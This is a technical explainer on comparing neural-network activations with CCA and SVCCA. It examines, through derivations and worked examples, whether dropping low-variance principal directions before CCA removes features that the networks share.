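# Does PCA before CCA lose low-variance features that neural networks share, and would joint non-Gaussian decomposition keep them?

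## How PCA, CCA and SVCCA compare two sets of activations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures what two sets of variables have in common when both describe the same cases. It finds a weighted sum of the variables in each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with earlier pairs, until there are as many pairs as variables in the smaller set. Machine-learning researchers use CCA to compare artificial neural networks. They feed the same inputs to two networks, record how strongly each neuron in a chosen layer responds, and treat the two records as the two sets of variables. They can then examine whether two networks that began training from different random weights represent their inputs in the same way, or when during training a layer reaches its final representation.

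Before running CCA on the responses, researchers often apply principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks the directions in a dataset by how much the data vary along them, and discard the lowest-ranked ones. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is the best-known form of this two-step procedure. Statisticians in neuroimaging, who use similar steps to combine two datasets on the same people, found that the first step can remove features that both datasets share. They proposed a joint non-Gaussian decomposition instead, which selects directions by how far their values depart from a bell curve.

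### The activation matrix

Suppose a layer has $p$ neurons and a researcher feeds the network $n$ inputs, say 10,000 images. The activation matrix $X$ has one row per input and one column per neuron. A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns, where $q$ can differ from $p$. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method of that name, treats a neuron as its column of $n$ numbers and a layer as the subspace that its columns span. That subspace contains every weighted sum of the layer's neurons, and the next layer of the network works with such sums.

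Each choice of weights $w$ defines a direction in activation space, and $Xw$ lists the layer's values along it, one per input. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents along such a direction, for example the presence of a wheel in a picture. Two networks share a feature if a weighted sum of activations in each gives the same values on the same inputs. A private direction has values that don't correlate with any activations in the other network.

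The calculations begin with centring, which means subtracting from each column its own mean. After that, the covariances are simple products:

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\frac{X^\top X}{n-1},\qquad \Sigma_{YY}=\frac{Y^\top Y}{n-1},\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}.$$

The first two matrices each describe how the neurons within one network vary together. The third, the cross-covariance, describes how neurons of one network vary with neurons of the other. The activations of the first network have variance $w^\top\Sigma_{XX}w$ along a unit vector $w$.

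### PCA and whitening

PCA starts with the direction of largest variance, then takes the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to it, and continues until it has $p$ directions. The singular value decomposition (SVD) delivers all of them at once. It factors the centred matrix as $X=USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the principal directions, the columns of $U$ hold the layer's values along those directions (scaled to length one), and the diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge 0$. The variance along the $i$-th direction is $s_i^2/(n-1)$, so the first $k$ directions account for the following share of the layer's total variance:

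$$\frac{s_1^2+\dots+s_k^2}{s_1^2+\dots+s_p^2}.$$

Truncation keeps only the first $k$ directions, where $k$ is usually the smallest number for which their combined share of the variance reaches a set level. This removes low-variance directions, along which activations vary little compared with the layer's total variance.

Whitening keeps every direction but removes the differences in variance. It divides the values along each principal direction by their standard deviation, which gives $\sqrt{n-1}\,U$, a table whose columns are uncorrelated and all have variance one. A direction that held 90% of the variance and one that held a millionth of it end up with the same variance. If a singular value is zero or nearly zero, the division fails or magnifies rounding error, so implementations drop such directions or add a tiny constant before dividing.

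### CCA as whitening followed by one decomposition

CCA looks for weights $a$ on the neurons of the first network and weights $b$ on those of the second that maximise the correlation between $Xa$ and $Yb$:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \frac{a^\top\Sigma_{XY}\,b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_{XX}\,a}\ \sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_{YY}\,b}}.$$

The maximum is the first canonical correlation. CCA finds each later correlation by repeating the search, requiring the new $Xa$ and $Yb$ to be uncorrelated with the previous ones. There are $\min(p,q)$ canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

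A change of variables turns the search into a single matrix calculation. Put $u=\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}a$ and $v=\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2}b$. The two square roots in the denominator become the lengths of $u$ and $v$, and since multiplying $a$ or $b$ by a positive number does not affect a correlation, one may fix both lengths at one. It remains to maximise

$$u^\top K v,\qquad K=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

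over vectors of length one. The answer is the largest singular value of $K$, and the later canonical correlations are its other singular values in order. Multiplying $X$ by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ whitens it, so $K$ is nothing other than the cross-covariance of the two whitened matrices. CCA thus amounts to whitening both activation matrices and taking the singular values of their cross-covariance. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, express the same fact through orthonormal bases: if $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are any orthonormal bases for the columns of $X$ and $Y$, the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$.

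The canonical correlations do not change if $X$ is replaced by $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. Such a matrix can rotate the activations, stretch them by different factors along different directions, or both. Because $XA(A^{-1}a)=Xa$, weighted sums can still produce all the same columns of values, so the search ends at the same maximum. Kornblith and colleagues explain why this property is attractive. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix $W$, then replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so it seems odd to say that the representation has changed.

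But a suitable $A$ can also change the variances of the directions to any values. Full CCA gives the same score for every such $A$, so its score doesn't depend on variance at all. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure with this invariance gives the same score to networks that match only in their large principal components and to networks that match only in their small ones.

### SVCCA step by step

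SVCCA puts a filter in front of CCA:

1. Centre both activation matrices and compute the SVD of each.
2. In each matrix separately, keep the leading principal directions that together account for 99% of the variance. Call the numbers kept $k_X$ and $k_Y$.
3. Run CCA on the two truncated matrices. This gives $r=\min(k_X,k_Y)$ pairs of matched directions and a canonical correlation $\rho_i$ for each pair.
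4. Average them into one score, $\bar\rho=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$.

Raghu and colleagues include the second step because they regard many low-variance directions in networks as mostly noise. Their printed formula for the average differs slightly from the one above. It divides by the size of the smaller layer, using symbols that elsewhere in the paper stand for the number of neurons before truncation. Taken literally, if the smaller layer had 500 neurons and 20 directions were kept, the score could never exceed 0.04. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the number of directions kept, as do Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Looking Inside LLMs*, and Raghu and colleagues evidently mean this too.

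CCA whitens its input, so the last direction PCA keeps counts as much in step 3 as the first, while a direction just below the cutoff has no effect. SVCCA therefore lacks CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues note that such a map leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if it also leaves the retained subspace unchanged.

Suppose two networks have two neurons each, and let $f$, $g$ and $h$ be unrelated quantities with variance one. The first network's neurons carry $100g$ and $f$, and the second's carry $100h$ and $f$. The shared feature $f$ holds about 0.01% of the variance in each network. Full CCA gives canonical correlations of 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. SVCCA with a 99% variance threshold keeps only $g$ from the first network and $h$ from the second, so its score is 0. If we multiply $f$ by 1,000 in both networks and divide the next layer's weights on it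 by 1,000, neither network's output changes. Full CCA still gives a mean of 0.5. But $f$ now holds just over 99% of the variance in each network, so SVCCA keeps only $f$ and its score is 1.

Real activations are less extreme, but dropping low-variance directions still changes the score a lot. *Introduction*, a tutorial notebook for the code released by Raghu's group, uses 10,000 test images to compare the second hidden layers of two networks trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. Each layer has 500 neurons. The mean canonical correlation is 0.41 with full CCA and 0.73 when CCA uses only the first 20 principal directions of each layer.

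The truncated layers do not have more in common. The 20 strongest pairs that full CCA finds in the same layers have a mean correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.73 when CCA is limited to the 20 leading directions of each layer. Some of that gap is due to chance, since full CCA can combine 500 neurons on each side, and its best 20 pairs reach 0.41 even on random noise of the same dimensions. But chance probably does not explain correlations near 0.96, which suggests that the notebook's very severe cut removes a fair part of what the two layers share.

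### Two readings of "99% of variance"

In the body of their paper, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. The formula in their appendix instead keeps the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the sum of all singular values. The two rules differ because variance is proportional to the square of the singular value.

Squaring gives extra weight to the large singular values, so the leading directions reach 99% sooner under the variance rule. The rule in the appendix never keeps fewer directions and can keep many more. For example, in a hypothetical layer of 500 neurons whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/500, the variance rule keeps 54 directions and the appendix rule keeps 468. The 32 directions that the appendix rule drops hold less than 0.01% of the variance between them. The risk that truncation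 deletes shared features is therefore much smaller under the appendix rule, but readers can't tell which rule a paper used if it reports only "SVCCA with a 99% threshold".

The tutorial notebook also sums singular values without squaring them. Its "fraction of variance explained" for the first 20 directions of the MNIST layer is 0.51, the sum of the first 20 singular values divided by the sum of all 500. The actual share of variance must be higher, because squaring gives the larger values more weight. The notebook then keeps 20 directions anyway, far too few to meet the appendix's 99% rule.

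### What public code and recent papers do

The official repository, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), has been a read-only archive since January 2023. Its main script computes CCA without the truncation, which users have to take from the tutorials. The script's threshold, 0.98 by default, applies to the correlations, not to variance. The script can average only the largest correlations, using just enough of them to make up 98% of the total.

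*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) reports SVCCA values from the official code with its 0.98 default, after removing only directions with variance below $10^{-10}$. A cutoff this low will usually remove little besides dead neurons, so the reported values are more like full CCA scores than like scores from SVCCA with a 99% variance cut.

Other public code uses different settings. The function in Ecco's *Analysis* module keeps 20 directions unless the user sets another number, and according to the documentation, a meaningful score depends on choosing that number well. Spectre's *Comparator Svcca* class uses a variance threshold of 0.99 by default but averages only five canonical correlations.

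Papers from 2026 vary in the same way. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, compare two self-driving planners, one built on a vision-language model and the other on a purely visual encoder. They cut at 99% and compute the share from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are variances, so they use the strict rule. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, study 23 language models from four families. They first select and standardise the coordinates, so variance no longer means what it does in raw activations. They then keep a small number of directions that capture the dominant variation in each model, and align the models with CCA. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) keeps 64 or 128 principal components of each model instead of a set share of variance. Huang and colleagues apply SVCCA to attention heads, the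 parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text, and replace the average with a sum that gives extra weight to the strongest correlations.

However, SVCCA is no longer the default choice. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of whether networks lose the data that developers try to make them forget, uses it only as a second measure. The paper considers SVCCA largely superseded, for networks with different random starting points, by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares inner products between inputs. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, still count SVCCA among the foundational measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines SVCCA in a way that equates low-variance directions with noise, which is the assumption behind the PCA cut.

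In Ang and colleagues' results, a cut at 99% of the variance leaves 28 directions from the 384-dimensional activations at the output of the encoders, and 78 from the 512-dimensional activations just before the planner chooses a trajectory. The cut also determines how many canonical correlations are averaged, which can mask a change. Between those two points, the number of correlations above 0.8 rises from 5 to 28, while the mean rises only from 0.61 to 0.63.

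In some language models, a variance threshold can remove even more directions, because nearly all the variance lies along one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the first principal component's share of the variance at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, over 65,705 activations. The share is between 90.75% and 93.28% in layers 3 to 7, compared with less than 5% in untrained copies of the network. A 90% threshold would keep only one direction in each of those trained layers, so SVCCA between two of them would reduce to an ordinary correlation coefficient. After the model's final normalisation step, the first component holds 6% of the variance and the second about 2%, so the same threshold would keep at least 40 directions.

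Truncating the SVD is the only step in SVCCA that excludes directions because of their variance. It is done separately for each network before CCA compares them, so it can remove a direction that has a strong match in the other network. This does no harm, and may well make the score more trustworthy, if the low-variance directions contain only noise and directions private to one network. But if they contain shared features, SVCCA will not detect the match, even when the two networks agree on those features perfectly.

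## The case for dropping low-variance directions

The case for truncation rests partly on the claim by Raghu and colleagues that many low-variance directions are "primarily noise". Truncation also reduces spurious correlations, which is some reason to use it even if the noise claim is only partly true. CCA on thousands of neurons finds high correlations between unrelated activations, and these correlations shrink when CCA has fewer directions to combine.

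### The noise claim and the 2017 experiments

It is unclear what "noise" means for a trained network, which normally gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input. Even a direction of tiny variance is then a fixed function of the input, without the measurement error that a brain scanner adds.

One possible meaning is numerical, since computers round their results and rounding matters most where the activations are small. As a related reason for truncating, Kornblith and colleagues note that small perturbations can change CCA's results a lot when a matrix's largest singular value is many times its smallest. Suppose two networks share a feature perfectly, the feature has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each, and independent errors with the same standard deviation enter both. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.5. If the feature had a standard deviation of 1, the same errors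 would leave the correlation at 0.999999. Both features still count equally in the final average, although the estimate for the low-variance feature is far less reliable.

Noise could also mean leftovers from the random starting weights. Training may hardly change some directions, which would then differ from one network to the next and have little effect on the output. The 2017 experiments are relevant to this second kind of noise.

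Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran SVCCA on corresponding layers and ranked the directions it found. They then projected a layer's activations onto the top few, discarded the rest and measured accuracy without retraining the network. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 dimensions of a fully connected layer. Subsets of individual neurons, chosen at random or for their high activations, had to be much larger to match this accuracy. In a toy regression task with one input and four outputs, 30 of 200 directions gave outputs very similar to those of the full layer. The group also compressed several top layers in succession, in one case to 35% of their original size, with hardly any effect on performance.

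These results support truncation in one respect. SVCCA drops the low-variance directions before it ranks any, so all 25 directions lay within the subspace that PCA had kept. The network could therefore classify photographs almost as well as before without the low-variance directions.

However, SVCCA ranked the directions by how well they match a second network, and the baselines were sets of neurons, so the experiment didn't test the 25 directions of largest variance. Accuracy can also stay high when many directions are lost, because an output layer takes one weighted sum of the layer below for each output. It therefore uses at most ten directions of that layer on CIFAR-10 and at most four in the toy task. The other directions may be noise, but they may also hold features of the photographs that don't help to tell the ten classes apart, and two networks could share such features in full.

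Kornblith and colleagues give another reason to expect networks to agree more along high-variance directions. In their plots of the CIFAR-10 test images, the first two principal components of an intermediate layer look alike in two networks trained from different random weights. They also point out that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the input directions of largest variance, at least in linear models. Since each layer's activations are the next layer's input, a network probably learns to use its low-variance directions late, if at all. But neither observation shows that the networks differ along their low-variance directions.

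### An example with 50 and 200 dimensions

Raghu and colleagues give another reason for running PCA first, using three hypothetical subspaces. Subspace $A$ has 50 dimensions. Subspace $B$ has 200, of which 50 match $A$ perfectly and 150 are noise. Subspace $C$ also has 200, of which 50 match $A$ perfectly and 150 are useful but different. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations whether $A$ is compared with $B$ or $C$, even though the 50 matched directions describe $B$ well and leave out most of what is in $C$. Raghu and colleagues say that counting the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance distinguishes the two cases.

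Whether PCA removes the noise in $B$ depends on the variances, which the example doesn't specify. If the 50 matched directions in $B$ each have a variance of 1, keeping 99% of the variance removes all of the noise only when each noise direction has a variance below about 0.0034. At a variance of 0.01, PCA keeps 99 noise directions. At 100, it keeps 149 and drops every direction that $B$ shares with $A$. The same cut would also remove the 150 useful directions in $C$ if each had a variance of 0.003. Truncation therefore separates useful from useless directions only if the useful ones have larger variance, which is the point in dispute.

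The cut doesn't change the SVCCA score in this example. $A$ has only 50 dimensions, so there are only 50 canonical correlations to average. All of them equal 1, whether PCA keeps 50 directions of the larger subspace or all 200.

Truncation is better supported by a comparison of two networks that both resemble $B$, each with 50 shared directions and 150 private ones. Full CCA gives a mean correlation of 50/200, or 0.25. Removing exactly the private directions raises it to 1. If those directions are left over from the random starting weights, 1 is arguably the better score, because the networks share every direction that training produced.

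### The score of unrelated activations

The figures of 0.25 and 1 would hold with unlimited inputs. In a finite sample, unrelated quantities correlate a little by chance, and CCA searches for the combinations that correlate most. The chance level, the score unrelated activations would get, can therefore be far above zero.

For squared correlations, the average chance level has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the width of the wider activation matrix and $m$ the width of the narrower one, with $n$ inputs and $p\le n-1$. With $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ as orthonormal bases for the columns of the narrower and the wider matrix, the canonical correlations are again the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$, so the mean of their squares is

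$$R^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2=\frac1m\,\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert Q_Y^\top x_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $Q_X$. Each term in the last sum is the squared length of what remains of a unit vector after projection onto the $p$-dimensional subspace of the wider matrix.

Centring puts every column in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If the two matrices hold independent Gaussian data, $x_j$ is equally likely to point anywhere in that space relative to the other matrix. Its squared length of 1 then divides equally, on average, among any $n-1$ perpendicular axes. Choose the axes so that $p$ of them span the subspace of the wider matrix. The expected squared length of the projection is $p/(n-1)$ for every $j$, and therefore

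$$\mathbb{E}\,[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}.$$

The formula does not depend on the width of the narrower matrix. It also gives the exact average over random shuffles of one matrix's rows, for any distribution of activations, so researchers can estimate a chance level by shuffling.

For two layers of 4,096 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated activations is 4,096/9,999, or about 0.41. Keeping only the 200 highest-variance directions in each layer lowers this to 200/9,999, or about 0.02. PCA selects each network's directions from that network's activations alone, so the selection doesn't raise the correlation expected by chance between unrelated networks.

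The average understates the problem, because researchers often look at the strongest correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review the theory of individual correlations when widths and sample size are large. For two independent Gaussian datasets of equal width, with a width-to-sample-size ratio $a=p/n$ below one half, the largest squared canonical correlation approaches $4a(1-a)$. If the datasets share one direction, with correlation $\rho$, that direction stands out from the chance correlations only when $\rho^2>a/(1-a)$. The table applies these results, and the review's formulas for the size and direction of the estimate, to the same two layers.

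| Two layers of equal width, 10,000 inputs | 4,096 directions each | 200 directions each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared correlation, unrelated activations | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Largest correlation, unrelated activations | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Weakest true correlation that stands out | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Estimate when the true correlation is 0.90 | 0.986 | 0.904 |
| Correlation between the recovered feature and the true one | 0.77 | 0.998 |

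At full width, CCA would estimate a true correlation of 0.90 as 0.986, barely above the 0.984 that unrelated activations reach, and would recover the shared feature poorly. If PCA first reduces the activations to 200 directions and the shared direction is among them, both the estimate and the recovered feature are nearly right. The theory also fits the tutorial notebook on MNIST digits. It predicts a largest chance correlation of about 0.44 for 500 neurons and 10,000 images, and the 20 most correlated pairs in the notebook's random noise averaged 0.41.

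Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that, in high dimensions, sizeable sample correlations don't imply that two datasets are related. They also note that tests of independence based on this theory need nearly independent samples. Language model activations at neighbouring positions in a text aren't independent, so the effective number of inputs is probably smaller than the number of rows, and the chance level is probably higher than the formula gives.

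This is a strong argument for using fewer directions, but not for choosing them by variance, because the distribution of the chance correlations doesn't depend on the covariances within either dataset. Choosing 200 directions at random would also lower the chance level to 0.02, as would keeping all 4,096 neurons and using about 205,000 inputs. More inputs are often easy to get for a neural network, at least compared with more patients for a brain study. Keeping the highest-variance directions is better than choosing at random only if shared features tend to lie in those directions.

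### Layers wider than the sample

With too few inputs, CCA gives perfect correlations even between unrelated networks. Each neuron's centered activations on $n$ inputs form a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If the neurons of two layers span subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$, these subspaces must overlap in at least $p+q-(n-1)$ dimensions whenever that number is positive, just as two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must share at least a line. Any vector in the overlap can be written as a weighted sum of either layer's neurons, so it gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With 5,000 inputs and two layers of 4,096 neurons, at least 3,193 of the 4,096 canonical correlations equal 1, assuming that no neuron is a weighted sum of the others in its layer. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) point out in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with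 very small sample support* that such correlations carry no information about the true ones.

If a single layer has at least as many neurons as the sample has examples, the problem also affects other similarity scores. Kornblith and colleagues consider every score that, like CCA, stays the same when we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix. They prove that if two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ of the same width both have rank $n$, the number of examples, any such score between $X$ and a third matrix $Z$ equals the score between $Y$ and $Z$. For example, if the width is exactly $n$, both $X$ and $Y$ are square and invertible, so $A=X^{-1}Y$ is also invertible and $XA=Y$. Multiplying $X$ by $A$ does not change the score, so the score cannot distinguish $X$ from $Y$, even if $X$ comes from a trained network and $Y$ is filled with random numbers.

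Layers this wide are common in image networks. To compare different convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues treat each channel at each image position as a separate neuron. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 neurons, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it somewhat unnatural that a similarity score could require more examples than the network saw in training.

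Truncation avoids forced correlations of 1 if the numbers of directions kept in the two networks add up to no more than $n-1$. The theorem also doesn't apply to SVCCA, because SVCCA lacks the invariance the theorem assumes. Keeping 99% of the variance can still leave too many directions, though, if many of a layer's directions have similar variance.

### Informative CCA

Researchers in signal processing have studied truncation before CCA under explicit assumptions. Their version is informative CCA, which *Improved Detection of Correlated Signals in Low-Rank-Plus-Noise Type Data Sets* (2018) presents as a way to detect correlated signals. Prasadan (2025), in *Sliding Window Informative Canonical Correlation Analysis*, describes how it works. Each data matrix is the sum of a few strong components and a matrix of noise:

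$$X=\sum_{k=1}^{r_X}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top+G_X,$$

with a similar formula for $Y$. Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th component, $u_k$ holds its values over the samples, $v_k$ is its direction and $G_X$ is the noise. The method keeps the leading $r_X$ and $r_Y$ singular vectors of the two matrices and runs CCA on those. This is the same calculation as SVCCA with a different stopping rule, the number of signal components instead of a set share of the variance.

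Song and colleagues use Cauchy's interlacing theorem, a result on the singular values of nested matrices, to show that adding a direction to either dataset can raise the estimated canonical correlations but never lower them. Keeping too many directions therefore inflates all the correlations, while keeping too few leaves out part of the shared signal. The theorem also explains why, in the MNIST notebook, cutting to 20 directions lowered the 20 strongest correlations but raised the average score. Truncation can't raise the strongest correlations, so the average can rise only because it is taken over fewer of them.

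One of Song and colleagues' simulations uses two datasets, each with 20 variables and 30 samples. The datasets share three signals of variance 1.5, with true correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each also has two private signals of variance 5. Without truncation, CCA would return at least ten correlations equal to 1. The estimates come closest to the truth when PCA keeps five directions, enough for the two private signals and the three shared ones. With more than five, CCA overestimates every correlation, and with fewer it underestimates the three real ones. Truncation works here even though the shared signals are weaker than the private ones, because each dataset has only two private signals to keep along with them.

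Prasadan proves that, in a version of the method for streaming data, the estimated canonical directions and correlations approach the true ones if the errors in PCA's estimates of the signal components shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the number of components is known and that their strengths and correlations stay above fixed positive limits. It therefore covers only shared signals that PCA can find in each dataset separately, not those too weak for PCA to tell from noise.

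Signal-processing researchers have raised this limitation themselves. Nadakuditi, who helped develop informative CCA, asked in a 2013 paper whether the most informative components of a noisy matrix are always the principal ones, and gave a counterexample. Song and colleagues caution that the components with the most variance in one dataset need not be the ones that correlate with the other, and that rules such as keeping 70% of the variance work only in specific scenarios.

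*Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024) simulates data in which private signals far outnumber shared ones. PCA had trouble detecting shared signals that were only about as strong as the private ones, and more samples helped only slightly. Keeping as many dimensions as there were private signals made weaker shared signals detectable, but accuracy levelled off well below its maximum. With 30 dimensions kept, sampling error could also make correlations look nearly twice as high as they were. A regularised form of CCA, which stabilises the whitening step, detected shared signals at every strength tested, but with some loss of quality.

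For network activations, the benefit of truncation therefore depends on how high the shared features rank by variance. Suppose one of them ranks 1,000th in both layers. With 10,000 inputs, keeping the top 200 directions gives a chance level of 0.02 but removes the feature. PCA must keep 1,000 directions to retain it, which raises the chance level to 0.10. More inputs would lower the chance level at either cutoff, but they would not restore a feature that PCA had removed.

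## The case that dropping them loses shared features

PCA truncates each network separately, so the directions it keeps depend only on $\Sigma_{XX}$ for $X$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ for $Y$. The canonical correlations also depend on the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XY}$. Two networks with the same variances can share their highest-variance directions, their lowest-variance directions or none, so no rule based on variance alone is certain to keep the shared ones. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, makes the general objection that the assumptions behind PCA carry over into the CCA solution.

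### A shared direction with 0.5% of the variance

Suppose each of two networks has three uncorrelated directions, with variances of 90, 9.5 and 0.5. The third direction has identical values in both networks and the other two are private. The covariances are then

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\Sigma_{YY}=\begin{pmatrix}90&0&0\\0&9.5&0\\0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

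Whitening divides the only nonzero entry of $\Sigma_{XY}$ by $\sqrt{0.5}\cdot\sqrt{0.5}$, which makes it 1. Full CCA therefore gives canonical correlations of 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33.

The variances add up to 100, so the first direction holds 90% and the first two hold 99.5%. A 99% threshold therefore keeps two directions in each network. The block of $\Sigma_{XY}$ for those directions is all zeros, so both remaining correlations and the SVCCA score are 0. Any threshold up to 99.5% would drop the shared direction, and the 90% threshold that Wang and colleagues use for language models would keep only the first direction.

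The 99% rule keeps the feature under its other reading, which sums singular values. These are proportional to the square roots of the variances, about 9.49, 3.08 and 0.71. The first two make up only 94.7% of the sum, so the rule keeps all three directions and the score is again 0.33.

Truncation helps when the small directions are the private ones, as in the earlier comparison of networks with 50 shared directions and 150 private ones, but the result still depends on the truncation rule. Suppose each network has two shared directions with variance 50 and 98 private directions with variance 0.01. Full CCA averages two correlations of 1 and 98 of 0, which gives 0.02. The two shared directions hold 99.03% of the variance, so a 99% variance cut keeps only those two and gives a score of 1. The singular-value rule keeps 98 directions and gives 0.02, so the rule that kept the shared feature in the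 first example obscures the similarity here.

The error in the first example is more serious, though, because nothing computed after the cut can recover the feature. In the second example, given enough inputs, a researcher who looks at the full list of correlations will see two that equal 1, whatever the average is.

Real features seldom line up with a single principal direction, so truncation will usually weaken a match without removing it completely. Suppose two networks share one feature, with canonical correlation $\rho$. Let $s_X$ be the fraction of the feature's variance that a linear regression on the kept directions of the first network can explain, and $s_Y$ the same fraction for the second. In whitened principal coordinates, the cross-covariance is $K=\rho\,c\,d^\top$, where $c$ and $d$ are vectors of length one. Truncation deletes the later entries of both vectors. The kept part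 of $c$ has squared length $s_X$ and that of $d$ has squared length $s_Y$, so the correlation after truncation is

$$\rho'=\rho\,\sqrt{s_X\,s_Y}.$$

If the kept directions explain half of the feature in each network, a perfect correlation falls to 0.5. This fall doesn't depend on the variance of the dropped directions, so dropping a direction with a millionth of the variance can lower the correlation as much as dropping one with a tenth.

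### Jolliffe's warning about regression

Statisticians argued about dropping low-variance components long before anyone compared neural networks. In principal component regression, an analyst replaces correlated predictors with their principal components and uses those to predict an outcome. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected to analysts' habit of deleting the low-variance components without checking whether they predicted the outcome.

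Regression is the special case of CCA in which the second dataset has one variable. The single canonical correlation is then the multiple correlation coefficient $R$. Because principal components are uncorrelated with each other, its square is a plain sum,

$$R^2=r_1^2+r_2^2+\dots+r_p^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation between the outcome and the $i$-th component. Deleting a component costs exactly $r_i^2$, however large or small its variance. This holds for any data.

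How often the small components matter is an empirical question. Jolliffe traced part of the misconception to two well-known textbook examples in which only the large components had mattered, the first three of five in one and the first six of thirteen in the other. A later analysis of the second example found that the seventh, eighth and twelfth components were also useful. Mosteller and Tukey had argued more generally that small components were unlikely to be important because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean".

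Jolliffe answered with four cases. In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, one of the six important components held 0.06% of the variance. In a forecast of the monsoon's date from ten weather variables, the smallest component held less than 1% of the variance but was the third most important predictor. An economic example with six variables needed two components that held 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance.

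The fourth case is predicting the height of the cloud base above an airport. Cloud height depends on humidity, which can be measured by the difference between the surface temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures rise and fall together. If they have equal variance and correlation $r$, their sum holds a share $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance and their difference holds $(1-r)/2$. When the correlation is above 0.98, the difference holds less than 1% of the variance, so PCA that keeps 99% of the variance drops it. Jolliffe checked this with data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, adding sea-surface temperature as a third predictor. The last component was roughly the difference between surface temperature and dewpoint. It held 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

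Two neurons that respond almost identically have the same structure, so the small difference between them could also carry a feature. But the example gives no reason to think it usually does. Jolliffe suspected that such cases were rather common in practice, but four examples picked to refute a rule can't establish how common they are.

### PCA before ICA

A similar dispute arose over independent component analysis (ICA), which neuroscientists use to separate the sources that contribute to a brain recording. ICA looks for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. Like CCA, it ignores variance, so running PCA first introduces a preference for high-variance directions. *Dimensionality Reduction and Channel Selection of Motor Imagery Electroencephalographic Data* pointed out in 2009 that this practice assumes the relevant brain activity lies in the first few principal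 components, and that nobody had verified this assumption quantitatively for neuroimaging data.

Risk, Matteson and Ruppert (2019) explained in *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis Via Maximum Likelihood* that an interesting component may be spread over several principal components, and that if PCA discards those, ICA cannot recover it. They proposed a model that includes Gaussian noise components alongside the interesting ones. *Simultaneous Non-Gaussian Component Analysis (SING) for Data Integration in Neuroimaging* (2020), which introduced SING, repeats the objection that the directions of largest variance are in general unrelated to the non-Gaussian signal.

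Spreading puts even large features at risk. For example, a layer might have two neurons with activations $x_1=f+g$ and $x_2=f+0.9g$, where $f$ and $g$ are unrelated and have variance one. The feature $f$ contributes just over half of the layer's total variance. But separating $f$ from $g$ requires the weighted sum $10x_2-9x_1$, which depends on the small difference between the neurons. The leading principal direction is close to the sum of the two neurons and holds 99.93% of the variance. A 99% variance cutoff keeps only that direction, which mixes $f$ and $g$.

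Now let a second network mix the same $f$ with a private $h$ in the same way. Full CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0. After the cut, each network has one direction left, and these two directions have a correlation of 0.52. Removing 0.07% of the variance nearly halves the correlation for the shared feature, even though the feature was never small. This happens because $f$ and $g$ lie along nearly parallel directions.

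### What a 99% cut did to brain recordings

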